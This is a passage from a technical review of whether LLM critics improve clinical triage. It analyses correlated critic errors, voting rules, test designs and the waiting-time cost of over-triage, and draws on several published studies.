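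Let α be the probability that the critic accepts a given missed emergency in a single round. If α were 0.4 for every such patient, a share of 0.4^k would remain in the queue after k rounds. In Han's theory, α varies between patients, and the share that remains is the average of α^k. Early rounds remove the obvious emergencies, which have a low α, so the patients left for later rounds are those the critic is most likely to miss again.

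Han measures this effect by the correlation between two verdicts on the same error. At 0 the rounds are independent, and at 1 the critic always repeats itself. If α follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters a and b, the average α is a / (a + b), the correlation is 1 / (a + b + 1), and the share of misses remaining after k rounds is

a / (a + b) × (a + 1) / (a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1) / (a + b + k − 1)

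With an average of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.3, a is about 0.93 and b is 1.4. The shares remaining after one, two and three rounds are 40%, 23% and 16%, compared with 40%, 16% and 6% for independent rounds.

False alarms can be correlated too, because the critic may keep objecting to the same healthy patients. The next table applies Han's formulas to the cohort. The three middle columns give the false alarms per emergency recovered in that round.

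| How verdicts repeat | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Emergencies still missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rounds | 14.25 | 32 | 72 | 0.6 |
| Misses correlated at 0.3, false alarms independent | 14.25 | 46 | 92 | 1.6 |
| Both correlated at 0.3 | 14.25 | 32 | 51 | 1.6 |
| 3 of the 10 misses undetectable, false alarms independent | 14.25 | 90 | 566 | 3.0 |

Correlation between the critic's errors in different rounds always leaves more emergencies in the queue, but it doesn't always make a round more harmful. If the critic repeats its false alarms as consistently as its misses, later rounds add few errors of either kind. The worst case is a critic that misses the same emergencies every time but raises false alarms at random, because each round then escalates more healthy patients and finds almost no new emergencies.

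Repeating the critic's check can even make its approval less trustworthy. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are wrong at the start, and the verifier accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 78.7% after five rounds, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. Fewer correct answers than wrong ones pass almost every time, so repeated checks eventually eliminate correct answers faster. In triage, emergencies would then make up a growing share of the patients left in the queue. Han has tested the theory only on simulated verdicts, so it is unknown how often real critics behave this way.

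The critic should run another round only if that round will add fewer false alarms per recovered emergency than the agreed cost ratio. If rounds are independent, the invented critic should not run at a ratio of 10, but should run once at 20, twice at 50 and three times at 100. If three of the misses are undetectable, it should run only once at 50 and twice at 100.

To find out which case applies, a hospital can run the critic twice on emergencies that its own generator missed. Han stresses that the errors must come from that generator, because a critic may be good at spotting other models' mistakes and still share its own generator's blind spots. If m1 is the share of verdicts that accept the error and m2 is the share of cases in which both verdicts do, then

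correlation = (m2 − m1²) / (m1 × (1 − m1))

Suppose the critic accepts the error in 40% of verdicts, and accepts it in both of two rounds in 23.2% of cases. If the rounds were independent, it would accept the error twice in only 16% of cases, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.3. Two verdicts per case are too few to show whether some emergencies are completely undetectable. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per case were hardly enough to distinguish errors that the verifier always accepted from errors it accepted 97% of the time, but fifty were enough.

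The third round recovers less than one patient per 1,000 in every row of the table, so few hospitals will have enough reviewed cases to measure its value. One round is a sensible default. Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding rounds if the correlation is high. For the man on warfarin, the new evidence could come from asking him which medicines he takes.

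### Several critics and one vote to escalate

Three critics that each review the patient once, with any objection enough to escalate, give the same results as three rounds. A panel can also require two objections before escalating. The table gives the results for the cohort if each critic catches 60% of the misses and wrongly objects to the decisions for 10% of the other patients.

| Rule | Independent critics: recovered | Independent critics: false alarms | Correlation 0.3: recovered | Correlation 0.3: false alarms |
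|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 6.0 | 85.5 | 6.0 | 85.5 |
| At least two of three object | 6.5 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 62.3 |
| Any of three objects | 9.4 | 231.7 | 8.4 | 177.9 |

With independent critics, the two-vote rule is better than a single critic on both errors. It produces fewer than 4 false alarms per recovered patient and is worthwhile at a ratio of 10, when a single critic is not. Escalating on any vote recovers another 2.9 patients but adds 72 false alarms for each, so it is worthwhile only at a ratio above 72. A correlation of 0.3 between critics removes much of the two-vote rule's advantage. The rule then produces about 10 false alarms per recovered patient, slightly too many to be worthwhile at the agreed ratio. High correlation is plausible even between different models. Han cites a test in which nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, provided about as much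 information as two independent votes.

*OccuTriage* (Sahu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of an any-vote rule in a related field. The system handles referrals to a British occupational health company, which assesses how health problems affect people's work. For each employee, the system chooses between a face-to-face and a video appointment, and between a doctor and a nurse. Two agents consider the type of appointment. Six others consider the choice of clinician, looking for substance abuse, safety risks in the job, disciplinary issues, mental illness, infectious disease and incidents that employers must report by law. Each agent gives up to five verdicts, and the majority verdict becomes its vote. If any agent votes for a face-to-face appointment, the employee gets one, and if any agent votes for a doctor, the employee sees a doctor.

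Sahu and colleagues tested the system on 2,589 cases. These are the error rates, as percentages of all cases, with Asclepius, a small language model trained on synthetic clinical notes.

| | Appointment: under-triage | Appointment: over-triage | Assessor: under-triage | Assessor: over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19.8 | 27.2 | 6.8 | 32.3 |
| Single agent, reasoning step by step | 14.3 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 24.8 |
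| OccuTriage | 9.8 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| Human experts | 11.8 | 14.4 | 9.0 | 15.0 |

OccuTriage made fewer errors of both kinds than the single agents. It also had less under-triage than the human experts and slightly less over-triage. The any-vote rule can't have caused the drop in over-triage, because if the agents' votes stay the same, changing from a majority rule to an any-vote rule can only add escalations. Something else must have improved the decisions, perhaps the narrower questions, the retrieved medical and job information, or the repeated verdicts.

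The repeated verdicts could prevent many false alarms. Suppose six agents each raise a false alarm in 10% of verdicts, independently. If each voted once, at least one would raise a false alarm for 47% of the people who didn't need a doctor. If each first took a majority of five verdicts, the figure would be 5%. But with the majority rule, an agent that notices a danger in only 40% of its verdicts would vote for a doctor just 32% of the time.

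The study has no run that changes only the voting rule. Its comparisons add retrieval, worked examples or step-by-step reasoning to a single agent. Sahu and colleagues also modelled the system on the company's triage rules. If those rules send an employee to a doctor whenever any of the six concerns applies, the any-vote rule follows the definition of a correct answer rather than adding a bias toward caution. Sahu and colleagues do not explain who decided the correct answers, which makes the comparison with human experts harder to interpret.

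A cautious member has much less influence if the majority decides. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, tested panels of up to four agents on 353 visits to a children's emergency department. One agent had instructions to put safety first and another to look for red flags. The majority chose the ESI level, and ties went to the more urgent level. The panels did no better than a single model, with about 33% disagreement with the nurses' levels and 25% under-triage. Most of the disagreements were still under-triage, perhaps because the other agents could outvote the cautious ones.

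Letting agents revise their answers over two rounds made the results worse. Disagreement rose above 43%, and clinically significant over-triage reached 14 to 16%. The nurses' levels are an imperfect standard, and the visits had unusually complete records, but the results don't support adding discussion by default.

### Letting a second model reject an escalation

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with up to three tiers of agents, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent gives a risk level, its confidence and its reasons, and says whether the case should go to a higher tier. One request is enough to refer the case, but the higher tier can reject it and return the case with feedback. A final agent then reads all the opinions and makes the final decision. A referral gets the case reviewed by a more senior agent but doesn't itself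 raise the patient's urgency.

Letting a second model reject the critic's objections can reduce false alarms. Suppose it reviews the invented critic's 91.5 objections and rejects 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The system then recovers 5.4 emergencies for about 26 false alarms, or 4.75 false alarms per emergency, which is worthwhile at a ratio of 10. The second model loses some of the emergencies the critic caught, but it creates no new misses compared with the generator alone, provided that a rejection restores the generator's level and cannot go below it. The final agent in Kim and colleagues' system has no such limit, so it can add both misses and false alarms.

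Their results do not show whether the power to reject helps in triage. The system beat the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks, including one called Medical Triage. It scored 62% on that benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the next best method scored 57%. But the benchmark contains 62 scenarios about ethical choices, such as how to allocate resources fairly, and does not test urgency levels. In the ablations, they removed agents and rearranged the tiers and models, but did not compare the system with and without the power to reject. Removing the first tier hurt performance the most, and putting the strongest models in that tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere. In a separate study of 20 scenarios, feedback from doctors raised accuracy from 40% to 60%.

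When a critic's error rates are still uncertain, the calculations favour using one round, a code-enforced floor at the generator's level, and a different model that can reject the critic's objections. That model reads only about 92 of every 1,000 cases, so it can be slower and more expensive than the critic. But if it rejects correct and wrong objections equally often, the system recovers fewer patients and still raises 14.25 false alarms for each one.

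## Testing whether the critic finds missed emergencies or only escalates more

Almost any critic that can only raise urgency will increase sensitivity, because even random escalation catches a few missed emergencies. A useful test is whether the loop catches them with fewer false alarms than the generator alone would raise at a lower decision threshold.

### The comparison at equal sensitivity

In the illustrative cohort, the generator alone catches 40 of the 50 emergencies and raises 95 false alarms. Adding the escalation-only critic raises the catch to 46 and the false alarms to about 180, a sensitivity of 0.92 at a false-alarm rate of 0.19. To judge the critic, the tester removes it, lowers the generator's threshold until the generator alone catches 46, and counts the false alarms. If there are more than 180, the critic has added information about which patients are emergencies. If there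 are fewer, the hospital would do better to lower the threshold and drop the critic.

The result depends on the shape of the generator's ROC curve, which a single operating point does not determine. Suppose the generator's risk scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for emergencies and one for everyone else. To fit the generator's operating point, the curves' means must be 2.12 standard deviations apart. Reaching 92% sensitivity without the critic would then require a false-alarm rate of about 24%, or 225 false alarms, about 44 more than with the critic. But a generator with a differently shaped curve might reach 92% sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 15%, with about 143 false alarms, and using the critic would then be harmful because it would produce more false alarms at the same sensitivity.

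A generator that writes only a triage level has no threshold to lower, so the tester can ask it for a probability, or run it several times on each patient and count how often it escalates. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026), an agent diagnosed each of 551 hospital cases five times. Agreement among the five answers separated right diagnoses from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the probability the model gave to the words of its diagnosis. Five runs use about five times as much computing as one, but a critic also needs extra model calls, so a fair test gives the generator alone the same computing budget as the generator with a critic.

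The test also needs many emergencies. With only 50, an observed sensitivity of 92% is compatible with a true value from about 81% to 97%. With 500, the range narrows to about 89% to 94%. This precision matters because, in the bell-curve example, the generator needs a false-alarm rate of 18.5% to reach 89% sensitivity and 32% to reach 95%, so an error of three points in matching the two systems' sensitivity could erase the critic's advantage. A hospital can add emergencies from past records because it calculates sensitivity only from emergencies and the false-alarm rate only from other patients. It should set the thresholds on one set of patients and compare the systems on another.

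### The arms to run

A full test runs several versions of the system, or arms, on the same patients and generator drafts. In the table, the neutral critic's results are invented, and the lower-threshold result comes from the bell-curve example.

| Arm | Emergencies caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, current threshold | 40 | 95 |
| No critic, lower threshold | 46 | 225 |
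| Random escalation at the biased critic's rate | 41 | 185 |
| Neutral critic | 43 | 121 |
| Biased critic | 46 | 180 |

The neutral critic should use the same model, record and powers as the biased one, so that only the skew differs. Telling it to use a cost ratio of 1, and checking that it does, is a better starting point than leaving the ratio out of its prompt, because a model given no ratio still acts on one, which may not be 1.

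Comparing the two critics shows how many false alarms the bias adds for each extra emergency found. The neutral critic finds 3 more emergencies and adds about 26 false alarms, or 8.6 per emergency. The bias finds another 3 and adds another 60 false alarms, or 20 per emergency. If the agreed ratio is 10 false alarms per emergency, the hospital should keep the critic and drop the bias. If the hospital tested only the biased critic, it would see an average of 14.25 false alarms per extra emergency and might reject the critic along with the bias.

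In the random arm, the system escalates as many of the remaining patients as the biased critic does, but selects them at random. If the critic finds no more emergencies than the random arm, it has only increased the number of escalations. Beating the random arm is easy, though. Random escalation would need about 608 false alarms to catch 46 emergencies, so a critic could catch the same number with far fewer false alarms and still do worse than a lower escalation threshold.

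Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Verification Mirage* when they tested a stricter way for models to check answers about medical images. They withdrew approvals at random, aiming to match the number withdrawn by the stricter method. The design is worth copying, but the published error rates suggest that the numbers didn't match. The random arm appears to have withdrawn about 9% of approvals, while the stricter method withdrew 19% of correct approvals and 44% of wrong ones. Testers should therefore check the actual escalation rate in each arm as well as the intended one.

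### A critic that did not improve diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues compared a system with and without a critic. Its main agent, built on the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air, questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. In one version, the agent could first consult a critic built on MedGemma, which reviewed its list of possible diagnoses and pointed out weaknesses and dangerous alternatives. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it.

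The difference of 1.3 percentage points is about seven of the 551 cases, so it is weak evidence that the critic did harm. It does count against the assumption that a second model with medical training will improve the first one's answers. The critic came from a different model family and had instructions to look for danger, yet overall accuracy did not rise. Consulting it was optional, which may have weakened its effect.

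The result doesn't show how the critic affects triage, because diagnostic accuracy gives every error the same weight. If the critic leads the agent to change a correct diagnosis of pneumonia to a blood clot in the lung, accuracy falls, but the patient may need urgent care either way. If it leads the agent to change a wrong diagnosis of a urinary infection to appendicitis, which is also wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the urgency assigned to the patient may rise. A critic that draws attention to dangerous alternatives could therefore lower diagnostic accuracy and still reduce under-triage, or it could just increase over-triage. To find out, researchers would have to record a triage level for each case with and without the critic. They would also have to include patients who could safely have waited, because all 551 patients in the study had one of seven acute illnesses.

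### A large gain without an isolated critic

*TriAgent* (2026) reports a much larger effect. The system combines several language-model agents, a search over 49,000 past hospital notes, drug safety checks and a critic. Its test set has 1,000 emergency visits, split almost equally among ESI level 1, level 2 and levels 3 to 5. For each visit, the system received the patient's vital signs and an incomplete first-person account that a language model had written from the hospital notes. It recognised 85.0% of the level 1 patients. A single call to the same language model, with or without similar past cases, recognised at most 14.7%.

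The critic probably doesn't explain this gain, because a separate classifier, trained on 415,423 past triage decisions, sets the urgency level. It labels a patient critical when the probability of level 1 exceeds 18.3%. If the probabilities are calibrated, this threshold amounts to counting a missed level 1 patient as about 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The two simpler systems had neither the classifier nor its low threshold.

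The critic checks that the safety tools ran, that the final note contains no blocked drugs, that the system searched for similar cases when it should have, and that the proposed treatments are medically plausible. It does not check whether the urgency level is too low, and patients on the emergency pathway skip the critic altogether.

*TriAgent* compares the system with a version that has no critic, but it illustrates the difference with a single case and gives no triage results for that version. It also reports that the critic sent back 38.2% of 395 logged cases at least once. The system excluded a proposed action on safety grounds in 20% of the cases sent back and 11% of the others. That difference may arise because risky treatment plans lead to both objections and exclusions.

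The paper doesn't compare the full system with its low-threshold classifier run without any agents, which might recognise nearly as many level 1 patients. It attributes the full system's advantage to its architecture rather than to extra information, because giving the simpler systems vital signs barely helped them. But the classifier was also trained on hundreds of thousands of nurses' decisions, and the simpler systems were not.

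The system's accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points across three runs on all 1,000 patients. Only half of the patients received the same urgency level in all three runs. Anyone testing a critic in such a system should run each arm several times before interpreting a difference of one or two points.

### Why a neutral critic lets errors through

A critic that isn't deliberately biased may still approve most of the generator's mistakes. Jin and colleagues had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model, in a fresh context, whether its own answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. In 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, they were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. In triage, a critic like this would leave most under-triaged patients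 at the urgency level the generator gave them.

Using one model as both generator and critic makes the problem worse. In a second experiment, each model judged wrong answers from all six models without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5 after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a critic that accepts half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

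Hiding the draft and having the critic triage the patient from scratch may not avoid this, because a model that overlooks the danger of warfarin when it writes the draft will probably overlook it again. In a similar test by Jin and colleagues, models answered questions again without seeing their first answers. In 79% of the cases they had originally got wrong, the new answer matched or was compatible with the original error, and only about 8% of the new answers were correct.

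Asking a narrower question worked better. In the stricter method, called MirageCheck, the model answers the question again, turns any disagreement between the two answers into a question about something visible in the image, and examines the image without seeing either answer. It keeps its original approval only if that observation supports the answer. With this method, the models accepted about 40% of wrong answers and used roughly nine model calls per question. The triage equivalent would be to replace "Is level 4 correct?" with "Does this patient take a drug that stops blood from clotting?" None of these studies tested that version.

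Models also have low error recall in text-only tasks, meaning they flag few of the errors present. Xu and colleagues had two language models look for mistakes in their own answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The smaller model flagged 12.5% of its wrong answers, and the larger one flagged 8.8%. Nearly half of the answers they approved were wrong. A critic with the smaller model's recall would find about one of the ten emergencies that the generator missed in the cohort.

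Better generators make mistakes that are harder to detect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The stronger generators contradicted themselves less often and tended to carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument. Replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o brought little benefit when the generator was strong. These are older models, but the pattern is another reason to retest the critic after upgrading the generator.

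Adding critics from other companies may help less than expected, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula for n equally correlated votes gives

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The nine judges that Han cites were worth about two independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, any number of judges would be worth at most about 2.3 independent votes.

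### Finding more errors and inventing more

If a neutral critic misses most errors, a designer can make it readier to object. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied the drawbacks of doing this for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, but it also reported more nonexistent problems than people did.

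The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the model. For each piece of code, they generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest total of

estimated quality + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also contain more false or trivial complaints. The bonus therefore plays a similar role to the cost ratio in a biased critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because comparing settings would have required an expensive training run for each. A triage team, by contrast, can choose a setting from an agreed cost ratio and the measured errors.

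People working with CriticGPT did better than the critic alone at any setting. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but had fewer invented bugs, largely because they deleted its bad suggestions. This supports letting a person or another model reject the critic's objections. However, contractors took about 50 minutes to write a critique, far longer than triage allows.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who reread the answer alongside the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic may have picked out worse answers, but reading the critiques may have led people to mark them down. Having reviewers reread the flagged answers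 without the critiques would separate the two effects.

Inserting bugs could also be useful in triage. A tester can take emergencies that the generator rated correctly, change the drafts from level 2 to level 4, and count how often the critic objects. This produces many test cases with little effort. But McAleese and colleagues caution that inserted errors differ from natural ones, so these cases can supplement the generator's real misses but not replace them.

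Later measurements show that the balance still varies widely. The next table applies error rates from mathematics and medical image questions to the 865 patients whom the generator left in the queue. Two rows come from verifiers that Gupta and Joshi describe, a general language model and AceMath-7B-RM, which was trained to score mathematics answers. The false-objection rate for Xu and colleagues is calculated from their other published rates.

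| Verifier | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Emergencies recovered, of 10 | False alarms, of 855 | False alarms per emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check by the smaller model, Xu and colleagues | 12.5% | 0.5% | 1.3 | 5 | 4 |
| General language model, Gupta and Joshi | 66.4% | 16.2% | 6.6 | 139 | 21 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, Gupta and Joshi | 98.0% | 39.2% | 9.8 | 335 | 34 |
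| Ordinary self-check on one image dataset, Jin and colleagues | 27.5% | 14.8% | 2.8 | 127 | 46 |
| MirageCheck on the same dataset, Jin and colleagues | 59.7% | 31.4% | 6.0 | 269 | 45 |

The table shows how much the share of correct objections depends on the share of wrong drafts, but it does not rank these models as triage critics because the tasks differ. In the mathematics test, about half of the answers were wrong and 96% of the smaller model's objections were right. In the cohort's queue, where only 1.2% of patients are missed emergencies, the same error rates would make about 21% of its objections right. Acting on them would still be worthwhile at a cost ratio of 10, but almost nine of the ten missed emergencies would stay in the queue.

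MirageCheck caught more than twice as many wrong answers as the ordinary self-check on the same dataset, but it also rejected more than twice as many right ones, so the number of false alarms per emergency caught barely changed. This is still an improvement in discrimination, because a critic that simply objects more readily normally acts on weaker evidence, and each additional correct objection brings more false ones than the last. Even so, a critic with these rates would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 45 times as bad as a false alarm.

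### Scores that constant referral can win

To expose systems that refer almost everyone, *IyawoBench v2.0* proposes an Escalation Bias Index for its three triage levels, which are immediate referral, referral the same day and treatment at the clinic:

index = lenient sensitivity − specificity

Lenient sensitivity is the share of patients needing immediate referral who are not kept at the clinic. Specificity is the share of patients suitable for the clinic who are kept there. A system that always refers immediately has a lenient sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its index is 1. A system that treats everyone at the clinic scores −1, and a perfect system scores 0.

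However, a system that gets half of each group right also scores 0, so a score of 0 does not mean that a system is good. The index measures whether a system leans toward or against escalation, and it rises with both correct and unnecessary escalations. In the illustrative cohort, the generator alone scores −0.10, random escalation scores 0.02 and the loop with the biased critic scores 0.11. The index would show that random escalation and the critic each made the system more cautious, but not that the critic chose patients far better than chance.

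The index also inherits the weakness of lenient sensitivity, which counts an emergency as caught even when the model puts it one level too low. All three language models in the study scored 100% on that measure. On strict sensitivity, which counts only immediate referral, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B still scored 100%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 23% because it put 77 of the 100 emergencies one level too low.

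| Model | Lenient sensitivity | Strict sensitivity | Specificity | Escalation Bias Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 52.5% | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 77.5% | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 23% | 95.0% | 0.05 |

Llama 3.1 8B looks the best balanced of the three by the index. If strict sensitivity replaced lenient sensitivity in the formula, the model's score would be −0.72, a strong lean toward under-triage. A critic that moved those 77 patients up one level could save lives without changing the index or lenient sensitivity.

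*IyawoBench v2.0* also compares the models under three sets of penalties for errors. When the penalty is very high for missed emergencies and low for unnecessary referrals, always referring immediately has the lowest average penalty, 0.70 per patient, compared with 0.91 for Claude. When the penalty for unnecessary referrals is high, Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest average, 1.31, barely ahead of a rule that refers everyone the same day, at 1.33. These rules do well partly because half of the vignettes are emergencies. A tester can guard against this by adding an arm that always escalates and weighting the results to match the hospital's own mix of patients.

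## Counting the harm done by over-triage

The calculations so far counted every false alarm as equally harmful. In a hospital, the harm depends on how busy the urgent stream (the beds and staff that treat escalated patients) is. An extra patient delays almost nobody when the stream is half empty, but when it is nearly full, that patient delays everyone who arrives later, including emergencies that the generator would have caught without the critic.

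### The critic's effect on waiting times

Suppose the urgent stream can treat 250 patients for every 1,000 who arrive. In the illustrative cohort, the generator alone escalates 135, which is a load of 54%. The escalation-only critic adds an average of 6 emergencies and 85.5 false alarms, which raises the load to about 91%. In a simple queue with one treatment place,

mean wait = load / (1 − load)

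where the unit is the average time it takes to treat one patient. The critic increases the load by about two-thirds, but the mean wait rises eightfold, from 1.2 to 9.6 treatment times. The first half of its escalations adds 1.4 treatment times and the second half adds 7.

The formula assumes that patients arrive at random at a steady average rate, that treatment times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that false alarms take as long to treat as emergencies. It also assumes that staff treat patients in order of arrival and never speed up under pressure, and that no patient gives up waiting. A real department has several beds, and some hours are busier than others. With one treatment place and treatments averaging 12 minutes, the mean wait rises from 14 minutes to 116. Ten beds that share one queue, with an average stay of two hours, have the same total capacity. Their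 waits are shorter but still rise sharply, from a mean of about 1.5 minutes to 88.

The critic makes the 40 emergencies that the generator had already caught wait about 8.5 treatment times longer each, or 339 treatment times in total. It reduces the total waiting time of emergencies only if the six it recovers are treated, on average, more than 56 treatment times sooner than they would have been in the ordinary queue. With 12-minute treatments, that is more than 11 hours. Total waiting time doesn't measure all the harm, since a missed patient might go home untreated, but the added delay is too large to leave out of the count.

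### Putting the delay into the threshold

Let D be the cost of the delay that one more escalation causes to emergencies already in the urgent stream. An escalated patient takes up a place whether or not the escalation was right, so D applies in both cases. Leaving out the escalated patient's own wait, the threshold becomes

threshold = (C_FP + D) / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a missed emergency costs 20, an unnecessary escalation costs 1 in tests and staff time, and waiting costs 0.1 per treatment time for each emergency patient. Without D, the threshold is 4.8%. In the single queue, one more escalation adds about 0.8 treatment times to the total wait of emergency patients at the generator's load, and about 21 at the critic's. Including D therefore raises the threshold to 5.1% at the generator's load and 14.7% at the critic's. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios of about 18.5 and 6, although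 a missed emergency still costs 20.

Because the threshold and the load affect each other, a hospital has to calculate them together. It can choose a threshold, count the escalations, estimate the extra waiting from its own records or a simulation, then recalculate the threshold and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The next table uses the same invented costs to compare four designs per 1,000 patients.

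| Design | Load | Mean wait in the urgent stream | Cost without delay | Cost with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 54% | 1.2 | 295 | 300 |
| With the escalation-only critic | 91% | 9.6 | 261 | 305 |
| Same critic, but its patients queue behind the generator's | 91% | 2.0 for the generator's patients, 21 for the critic's | 261 | 281 |
| Critic plus a second model that can reject its objections | 66% | 2.0 | 213 | 222 |

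When waiting is counted, using the critic is slightly worse than having no critic, though it looks worthwhile when waiting is ignored. The critic still helps if the harm assigned to waiting is below about 0.09 per treatment time. Treating the critic's patients after the generator's protects the emergencies already caught, but the six patients the critic recovered then wait 21 treatment times. Adding the second model does the least harm, whether or not the hospital counts waiting.

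Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026), in *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, found a similar effect in a simulation of an Indian outpatient department with 368 synthetic patients. Their AI system reassessed the queue every five minutes and used patients' histories to look for hidden danger. Over a session, the number of high-urgency patients grew from 36 to about 178, and the number of critical patients from 13 to about 25. Critical patients waited 7.5 minutes on average under the AI system, compared with 0.9 under fixed rule-based triage, and high-urgency patients waited 52.2 minutes, compared with 1.1. High-urgency patients would have waited less, 31.8 minutes on average, if the hospital had treated everyone in order of arrival.

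The simulation generates the deterioration that the system detects, so it counts the escalations as correct. It measures crowding at the top of the queue, which correct escalations can also cause, but it does not measure the harm of false alarms. The averages also cover different patients, because the AI system's high-urgency group includes people whom the fixed rules left at lower levels.

### How often nurses over-triage

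Human over-triage rates depend heavily on the definition. Sax and colleagues found a 28.9% over-triage rate in California, but only about a quarter of the over-triaged visits, or 7% of all visits, involved patients assigned level 2 or 3 who used no resources before leaving the department. Over-triage rates differed 2.5-fold between the 21 hospitals, so a hospital needs its own baseline to measure what a critic adds.

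*Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) used a different standard at a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. At the end of each visit, the treating doctor assigned a second ESI level, knowing which tests the patient had needed and what had happened during the visit. Hinson and colleagues grouped the levels into three tiers (1 and 2, 3, and 4 and 5) and counted an error only when the nurse's level and the doctor's were in different tiers. This happened in 16,426 of 96,071 visits.

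The published percentages imply that about 8.3% of the Brazilian visits were over-triaged and 8.8% under-triaged. In California, there were almost nine over-triaged visits for every under-triaged one. Both the hospitals and the rules differ, and the Brazilian doctors probably knew the nurse's level when they assigned their own. Only about 1.6% of the Brazilian visits were over-triaged into the top tier, where they would compete directly with emergencies for a bed.

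Counting resources can also hide over-triage. Hinson and colleagues cite evidence that the triage level influences how many resources doctors use and whether they admit the patient. If a doctor orders two kinds of test because the nurse chose level 2, the level counts as correct under the Californian rules. A critic's unnecessary escalations could go uncounted in the same way while adding to the hospital's workload.

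### Crowding, deaths and mass-casualty events

Over-triage can kill someone through crowding only if it fills the urgent stream, this delays patients who need treatment, and the delay makes them worse. Research on crowding covers only part of this chain. *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding*, a systematic review, includes a study by Sun and colleagues of 995,379 adult admissions to 187 Californian hospitals. They measured crowding by the hours each hospital turned ambulances away, and compared each hospital's most crowded quarter of days with its other days. Patients admitted on the most crowded days had 5% higher odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 2% to 8%).

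Comparing days within the same hospital removes fixed differences between hospitals, and Sun and colleagues also adjusted for diagnosis and 30 other conditions. A severe flu week could still bring both more patients and sicker ones, so the association doesn't prove that crowding caused the deaths. The study also did not measure how much of the crowding came from over-triage, and departments fill up for other reasons, such as a shortage of ward beds. A hospital should therefore not use the 5% to calculate the harm done by each false alarm.

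The link between over-triage and delay is more direct in mass-casualty events, because there are more injured people than ambulances, operating rooms or surgeons. *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* describes how over-triage then gives scarce resources to people who do not need them and leaves less for those who would benefit more, but it does not measure the resulting deaths. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* analyses 13 simulated exercises with 1,309 casualties, in which responders over-triaged about three times as many casualties as they under-triaged. Because the casualties were simulated, the exercises show how often over-triage occurs but not how much harm it does.

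Trauma services tolerate much higher rates on ordinary days, such as the 81 to 95% over-triage in *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark*. They do so on the assumption that a team will still be available for the next patient. A critic tuned for ordinary days may be far too cautious after a train crash, so the hospital should decide in advance who can raise the critic's threshold and when.

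### What studies of AI triage measure

Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage. They pooled four that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults and found an average area under the ROC curve of 0.874. In each of the four, the model's area was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage. They then modelled how better discrimination might affect 10,000 emergency visits, and found that the AI-assisted systems missed 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but raised 45 to 120 more false alarms.

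That is about 1 to 10 extra false alarms for each miss avoided, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired, and fewer than the invented critic's 14.25. But these figures are projections, and where a study did not report how common critical illness was, Ashour and colleagues assumed a rate, typically 5 to 10%. They judged only one of the 14 prediction-model studies to have a low risk of bias, and none of the results measure a critic's effect on another model's decisions.

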